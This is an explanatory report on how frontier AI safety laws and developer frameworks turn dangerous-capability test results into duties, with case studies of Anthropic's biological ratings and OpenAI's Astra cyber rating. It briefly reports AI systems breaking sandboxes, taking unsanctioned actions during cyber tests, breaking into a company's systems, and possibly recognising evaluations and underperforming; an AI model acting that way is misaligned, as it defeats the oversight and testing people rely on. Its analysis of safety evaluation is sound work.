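# When Safety Test Results Oblige Frontier AI Developers to Change Their Safety Procedures

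## What critical-harm tests, risk thresholds and duties to amend are

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test these models for abilities that could help to kill many people or cause around a billion dollars in damage, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without a human directing it. Most of them also have a safety framework, a document that sets out how they run the tests, judge the results and reduce the risk. Laws use other names for it, such as "safety and security protocol" or "frontier AI framework". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

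A critical-harm test examines whether a model could cause or materially enable harm on that scale. A threshold is the level against which the developer compares the result. A duty to amend is an obligation to change the safety framework. The three are mostly separate, so a result that crosses a threshold can create several obligations for the developer without requiring any change to the framework.

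### From a test to a duty

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new model would help people without specialist training make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer recruits forty volunteers with some undergraduate biology and has them plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. Twenty may use the model and web search, while the other twenty may use only web search. Specialists mark the plans without knowing who wrote them. They judge that four of the search-only group's plans would work (20%), compared with ten of the model group's (50%).

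Someone has to interpret these numbers, and there is room for argument. The groups are small, so even if the model made no difference, a lead this large for the model group would turn up about one time in twenty. The harmless procedure may be easier or harder than the real one. The volunteers may also have got less out of the model than a determined user would, which evaluators call under-elicitation. If the developer weighs all this and concludes that the model gives people with basic training significant help towards a biological weapon, that conclusion is the finding.

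The developer then compares the finding with its safety framework's threshold, which reads roughly, "the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a biological weapon". The finding crosses that threshold. What the developer must do next depends on which laws and policies apply to it and where in the chain each one places its trigger, the fact or finding that brings a duty into effect. A duty may be triggered by crossing the threshold, or it may depend only on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

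### Apply safeguards, withhold, report, amend

The four possible duties are to apply safeguards, withhold the model, report, and amend the safety framework. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4532* (2026), a four-page bill from March 2026, contains all four, which makes it a useful short example even though its bar for critical harm is unusually low.

The Minnesota bill requires a developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. For the invented model, that might mean training it to refuse weapons questions, monitoring for misuse, limiting access, and protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. If deployment would still create an unreasonable risk, the developer must not deploy the model. So the same test result can lead to a release with safeguards or to no release, depending on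 how well the safeguards work.

The bill's reporting duty is separate. It gives the developer 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a "safety incident", meaning a known case of critical harm or an event, such as the theft of model weights, that provides evidence of increased risk. A test in which a model answered twenty volunteers too well probably doesn't count as a safety incident. The enacted laws have the same gap. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act, in the amended version that the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out, gives them 72 hours. In both acts an incident involves actual injury or other harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The volunteers'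 results would still become public if a large developer released the model, because it must then publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A developer that shelves the model doesn't have to publish this release report.

Under the Minnesota bill, the duty to amend is annual: each year the developer must review its protocol to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in industry practice, and modify it. If a test result arrived between reviews, the developer would therefore need safeguards before release but could leave the protocol unchanged until the next review. Read literally, the clause requires a modification every year, even if the developer finds nothing wrong. California and New York are looser, requiring a large developer to review its framework at least once a year but update it only "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material modification, it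 must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

The duty to amend is separate from the others because safeguards deal with the current model, while an amendment changes the procedure for testing the next one. Suppose the developer in the example had planned its biological test for the end of training, and learned only then that the model had crossed the risk threshold months earlier. A refusal filter would make that model safer to release but would leave the testing schedule unchanged.

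### Who owes these duties

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the same two tests to determine which developers they cover. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the total. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Smaller ones must still report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each new model, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that the governor signed the RAISE amendment on 27 March 2026. The New York law is not yet in force and takes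 effect on 1 January 2027.

Other laws and bills use different thresholds. The EU's is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that it applies to every company whose model is on the European market unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses cost instead, covering anyone who has trained a model with at least $100 million of computing at cloud prices. The Minnesota bill covers any person who has trained at least one AI model, including a student using a laptop.

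Computing power is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it, and even forecast it, before the model exists, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" and recommends using it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. California allows for some correction by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

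These two acts require a large developer's safety framework to cover ten topics. The central ones are the thresholds for recognising a dangerous capability, the safeguards to apply when a model may have it, and a review of both before the developer releases the model or uses it heavily in-house. The framework must also cover outside assessors, the security of model weights, incident response, internal governance, and how the developer will revisit the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. Neither act sets the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as the design of SB 53, in which the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to devise their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

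Kodama and Chen point out that a developer's commitments in its framework still bind it under SB 53, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. If the developer in the example had promised a misuse filter for any model that crosses its biological threshold, it would break the law by releasing the model without one. The act doesn't mention filters, so a developer that hadn't promised one wouldn't have this duty under it.

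### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The invented framework uses a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest what one might look like for AI: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Older industries have set actual numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, safety regulators commonly require operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would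 cost grossly more than they are worth.

AI developers have nothing so definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for how it set its risk tolerance. That developer's framework promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, words the assessors found vague and discretionary. They wanted a stated maximum risk, expressed as a probability and a number of lives or dollars lost.

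A test result of ten workable plans out of twenty is evidence about capability, but not about how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain materials, or how ready the health system is. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was, which can make a capability threshold stricter than the risk warrants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) found that capabilities were still being used as a proxy for risk.

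Ziosi and colleagues also describe the opposite error, underestimating risk. Many developers now measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. If the developer in the example had compared its new model with its previous one, and volunteers using the previous model had scored 45%, the gain would have been five percentage points instead of thirty. If a developer repeats this comparison with each new model, the total risk can grow substantially without any single increase looking serious.

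The usual argument against using risk thresholds alone is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers set risk thresholds first, use them to decide where the capability thresholds belong, and then make decisions mainly by capability. That seems sensible, and it also commits a company in advance, before it has a finished model and a reason to find the risk acceptable. But developers still have to make the difficult risk estimate, just at an earlier stage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. The phrase "significantly help" in the invented framework would not meet that standard.

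### What "reasonable risk" could mean

A law might require a developer to amend its safety framework if testing reveals "a reasonable risk" of critical harm. The phrase has two natural readings. It can mean a risk that there are reasonable grounds to foresee, which is a low threshold that the volunteers' results would very likely meet. It can also mean a risk that is reasonable to accept, as when people call a well-planned climb a reasonable risk. Under that reading, the developer would have no reason to amend its framework.

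No known bill, enacted or failed, uses the bare phrase "reasonable risk" as its trigger. Drafters use forms of "reasonable" in other phrases. An Illinois General Assembly bill has developers test for "reasonably foreseeable" critical harms, which states the low-trigger meaning explicitly. California's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, combined a duty of "reasonable care" with a risk that was "unreasonable", in the passage Lawfare quotes.

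"Unreasonable risk" is the main phrase in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and in the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the original act's ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" as a leading difference from California's approach. The phrase comes from negligence law, where whether a risk is unreasonable depends on more than its size. Fathom gives the example that driving at night is inherently risky but not necessarily negligent, while driving far over the speed limit at night on a winding residential road is negligent. By the same logic, a fairly small risk from an AI model can be unreasonable if a cheap safeguard would have removed it.

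SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead use "foreseeable and material risk" in their definitions of catastrophic risk. That phrase doesn't require weighing the danger against the burden of reducing it, and neither act defines "material". The framework must cover capabilities that "could pose" such a risk, so the possibility of a risk is enough. The resulting duties are correspondingly mild. The developer has to describe its thresholds and safeguards, carry out what it has described and publish summaries, whereas a finding of unreasonable risk under the original RAISE Act would have stopped deployment. Both acts also exclude risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. This is one reason the invented test includes a search-only group, without which the developer could not tell how much of the danger came from the model and how much came from information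 already on the web.

The term "intolerable" comes from the commitments that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The thresholds apply to the risk left after mitigation, and the companies could choose to define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

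Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer decides whether a risk is "acceptable" by comparing its estimate of the risk with acceptance criteria it set beforehand, leaving a safety margin. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, uses the word differently. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could meet that definition even if its developer left in place a risk that modest spending would have removed, an omission that would count as unreasonable under negligence law.

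### The Hand formula

The standard way to express the negligence test comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when a row of six broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, struck a tanker, whose propeller holed her below the waterline, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have saved her, but her attendant had gone ashore the previous evening and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. In his opinion, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the resulting injury, and the burden of adequate precautions. Calling these P, L and B, he held that liability turns on whether B is less than L multiplied by P:

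B < P × L

When the inequality holds, the precaution is due, and an owner who omits it is negligent.

If the barge is replaced by the billion-dollar harm in the AI laws, L is $1 billion. Before testing, the developer believes that P, the chance of its model leading to such a loss, is 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is $10,000, so the developer has no duty to adopt a safeguard that costs $500,000. If a test then raises P to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss becomes $1 million, twice the cost of the safeguard, and the developer must adopt it, even though the possible harm and the cost are unchanged. Hand likewise reasoned that a barge owner owes more care when a storm threatens, because the danger is greater.

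The calculation assumes that the safeguard removes the whole risk, but few safeguards do. A more careful version counts only the loss that the safeguard would prevent. If the $500,000 safeguard cut the risk by 40%, it would save $400,000 in expectation, which is less than it costs. The formula also yields a duty to take a precaution, the first of the four duties. It yields a duty to amend the framework only if a better procedure counts as a precaution with its own cost and benefit.

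Even without an AI statute, developers owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, as an article in Lawfare explains, and they may have to pay damages if their carelessness causes physical harm. A statute can add a duty that takes effect before anyone is hurt.

The formula's weak point is P, the probability of harm. With L at $1 billion and B at $500,000, the break-even probability is 1 in 2,000. If the developer's best estimate is 1 in 1,000 but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the expected loss is between $100,000 and $10 million. B falls within that range, so the formula gives no firm answer.

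An error of that size is easy to make. In the invented test, the model raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5. If planning were the only obstacle to an attack, P would rise by the same factor, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 40,000. The expected loss would be $25,000, and the safeguard would not be required. If an attack needed five separate steps of similar difficulty, and the model helped equally with each, P would rise by a factor of about 98 (2.5 to the fifth power), to roughly the 1 in 1,000 used in the worked example. The results from the forty volunteers are consistent with both answers, and choosing between them requires a model of how attacks happen, which the test did not examine.

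Airlines and nuclear operators can use records of past failures to build such models. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data on rare and very severe AI harms are sparse or absent, and that the use of expert judgement to fill the gap remains underexplored. Some researchers have begun to break attack scenarios into steps, estimate each step from benchmark scores and combine the results, so far for nine kinds of cyberattack. Even a good estimate can go out of date, because developers improve models after the assessment and users find ways around safeguards. The EU Code's safety margin is meant to absorb such errors, along with the under-elicitation that may have lowered the volunteers' scores. Koessler and colleagues point out that a firm risk threshold also gives the company, which usually does the estimating, an incentive to produce low estimates, and better data would not remove that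 incentive.

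## Biological and cyber tests that led developers to tighten safeguards

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial much like the hypothetical one with forty volunteers. The result came close enough to Anthropic's limit that the company tightened its safeguards. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards in August 2026, after testing how well an unreleased model could hack. Both companies acted before they were sure that their model had the dangerous capability. Their frameworks already called for stronger safeguards in such a case, so neither company had to amend its framework.

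### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Before it first activated level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic ran every Claude model under level 2 (ASL-2), which meant training the model to refuse dangerous weapons requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added protection against more sophisticated attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reached the capability threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

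Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025), which reports the models' test results, distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A poor score on a rule-out test shows that the model is below a threshold, while a good score on a rule-in test shows that the model has crossed it. Rule-in tests have a higher bar and usually involve human volunteers. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

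The trial with volunteers measured uplift, or how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already have. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use either Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points. Dividing by the internet-only score gave an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

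In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. The company also set limits for two long virology tasks that the models attempted on their own.

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition plan | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
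| Virology task 1 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the trial's threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the capability out. That was reasonable given how small the groups were. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have reached 2.8. The trial also could not have confirmed the capability, because even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, given the internet-only group's score of 25%.

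The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in limit on one virology task and between the limits on the other. A set of virology questions with images was no longer informative, because even Anthropic's previous model had beaten the human experts' average of 22.1%. Deloitte specialists who spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models noted substantially higher risk from Opus 4 at some steps towards a weapon. But they thought both models' errors would have stopped many real attackers, and every participant in the uplift trial made critical mistakes.

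Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. In its announcement, the company wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the higher level. Its policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and reserved the right to undo it if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3.

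The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are very large, the limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

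### Anthropic's ratings of its 2026 models

Anthropic's models have become much more capable since the ASL-3 decision. The current models' system cards use two newer thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

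Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, roughly the level it could not rule out in Opus 4. It has so far judged that none of them reaches CB-2, but with less confidence than before. In June 2026, it described its decision on Claude Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) puts that model below CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

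In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were.

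Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have put it above. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 rating found that the rating depended mostly on exercises with people, in which the models failed to give good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. Those are sensible things to look for, but they leave a lot to the assessor's discretion. Unless Anthropic publishes a threshold score or some other criterion, nobody outside the company can tell in advance which result would oblige it to change its rating.

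Anthropic has tightened its safeguards even without a CB-2 finding. It launched Claude Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries. Fable 5.2, the broadly available version of Mythos 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

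### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a weak stand-in for laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory performance with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, without an instructor or a protocol, they attempted five tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

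Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a statistically significant difference. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

This is some evidence that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3, but it is fairly weak because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled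 all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result is even weaker evidence about later models. A better model, or a specialised biology tool connected to it, may remove faults such as wrong DNA sequences. Users also get better at working with AI. These participants had only four hours of training with it, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to look at. The trial also studied novices, while the CB-2 threshold concerns teams with money and expertise. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer give this assurance for current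 models (quoted in The Western Journal, *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*, 2026).

The result of a safety test depends as much on the task as on the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. An attacker would need both knowledge and laboratory skill, so a developer that tested only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

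### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the British test

Cyber capability is easier to test than biological capability, because the model can carry out the whole attack on a simulated target. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or, above that, Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. This rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

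On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. In tests run by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control outside the browser when the browser opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports in *Assessing GPT-6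 Astra* (2026) that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Part of the delay was instead due to an earlier incident in which AI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back one large training run until 28 August. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company then released Astra, but at first only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber functions. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the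 risk of severe harm.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details. AISI told it only its objective, which was to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the chief administrator account in the company's research division.

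GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. AISI had reported only in April that a model had completed an earlier, much weaker network for the first time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

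Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Even so, AISI regards the results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network.

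OpenAI had assigned Astra the Critical rating three months earlier, so this result did not trigger the rating, but it adds evidence from outside the company. It is mainly relevant to the second condition, because the models devised new techniques to attack a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The test used a single simulated network, so it is much weaker evidence for the first condition, which concerns many real systems. Because the safeguards were off, the test also does not show how much risk remains in the public version.

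### What a sound test has to cover

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act leave the design of tests to the developer, so a finding's reliability depends heavily on what the developer chose to test. A reliable test must first avoid understating what the model can do. For Opus 4, Anthropic provided search and research tools, let the model reason at length and rewrote the prompts after studying its failures. A low score from a few plain prompts would have been weak evidence that the model lacked a capability. AISI likewise notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved the results on Zero Energy.

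Developers need to test a model without its safeguards to measure its capability, and with them to measure how much of that capability an attacker can still reach. Removing the safeguards can also change the model's ability. On one virology task, Anthropic's finished models scored higher than versions without harmlessness training.

When testing a model with its safeguards on, testers have to account for attackers who try repeatedly. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra did not refuse 8.5% of requests. If an attacker had that chance of getting past a refusal on each attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This shows why a high refusal rate is not enough by itself, but it is not an estimate of Astra's actual security, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts.

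Modified versions of a model need their own tests, because someone who steals its weights can fine-tune it (train it further) to remove its refusals or add specialist knowledge. Anyone can do the same to an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Testing a model without harmlessness training shows what it can do without refusals, but not what it could do with added knowledge. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Good results from tests with safeguards on will offer little reassurance about those models.

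A developer that tests its model without outside tools may also underestimate what an attacker could do. The novices in the laboratory trial struggled with cloning partly because general-purpose models made mistakes in sequence analysis. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make far fewer such errors.

Developers use models internally before releasing them, so a test shortly before release can be too late. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by the model as a route to serious harm during development, when there may be no malicious user. Testing can create the same danger. OpenAI reports that in an earlier AISI evaluation with live internet access and no cyber classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy.

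Finally, other people should be able to repeat the test, so they need to know the exact model version, the prompts, the tools, the time and money allowed, the marking scheme and the number of failed or abandoned runs. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance and fixed their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI. Such records also help a developer compare its own models. When Deloitte changed its rubric for Anthropic's uplift trial, it had to re-mark the results for an older model, Sonnet 3.7, before they could be compared with those for Opus 4. Some biological details are too dangerous to publish, and Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results from the public but shares its full assessment with outside testers.

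Even a sound test has a statistical limit. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all 50 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would have a (1 − 0.058)^50, or 5%, chance of failing every trial. An attacker who tried 40 times at that rate would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the 95% upper limit to 1%, the developer would need 299 failures in a row.

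Showing that a capability exists takes far fewer trials. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies, at the same confidence level, a true success rate of at least 78% on that network. Both calculations assume independent trials, and neither corrects for differences between the test and the real task.

### "Capability shown" and "capability not ruled out"

A framework can require stronger safeguards once tests show a dangerous capability, or as soon as they fail to rule one out. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the second trigger. The choice matters most when results are unclear, as they were for Opus 4.

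As a hypothetical example, suppose developers test 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Among the dangerous models, the tests show the dangerous capability in four, are inconclusive for five and wrongly rule it out in one. Among the 90 harmless models, the tests rule it out in 70 and are inconclusive for 20. If developers must add safeguards only when tests have shown the capability, four models get them and six dangerous models do not. If developers must add safeguards whenever tests have not ruled the capability out, 29 models get them and only one dangerous model does not, but 20 of the 29 did not need them.

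Those unnecessary safeguards obstruct legitimate work. Fable's classifiers stop legitimate biologists as well as attackers, and the harm would be greater if the framework required the developer to withhold the model. But waiting for proof of a dangerous capability gives the developer a reason to test lightly, because a capability that nobody looks for is unlikely to be found. A "not ruled out" standard reverses that incentive, since only good tests can release the developer from the duty to apply safeguards. Under this standard, however, developers may be tempted to set the passing mark too generously. The standard also becomes less useful as models improve. Once every new model beats the experts on virology questions, those questions can't rule out the capability in any of them, and the developer has to find harder tests or apply the safeguards to every model.

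OpenAI acted on both findings. It restricted internal work on Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability, and reached the firmer conclusion 25 days later. If it had waited for that conclusion, it could have spent those weeks developing the model under weaker controls. There is a good case for responding to an unclear result with measures that are undemanding and easy to reverse, and to a clear result with more burdensome ones.

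A dispute about another of Anthropic's thresholds shows how much the two triggers can differ. The system card for Opus 5.5 states that the company's internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration of its development. Mowshowitz recounts that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The estimate concerned an unreleased model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5.2. It does not establish a twofold acceleration, but it does not rule one out.

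### Models that recognise tests

These tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which would invalidate a finding that it lacks the dangerous capability, or it might follow the rules more carefully than usual. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

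The difficulty also affects encouraging results. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed environment for running programs), where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may simply be better behaved, but some of the improvement could come from its noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings. More realistic tests would also help, but one way to add realism is live internet access, which contributed to the unsanctioned actions in AISI's earlier evaluation.

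Test recognition is especially troublesome when judging misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Its listed limitations included the possibility that Anthropic's models recognise evaluations more often than the company believed.

METR reviewed that part of the risk report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance will weaken as the models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review would not trigger a framework that required action only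 after tests had shown dangerous misalignment, but a "not ruled out" standard would probably already apply. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

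## Unreasonable risk in California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

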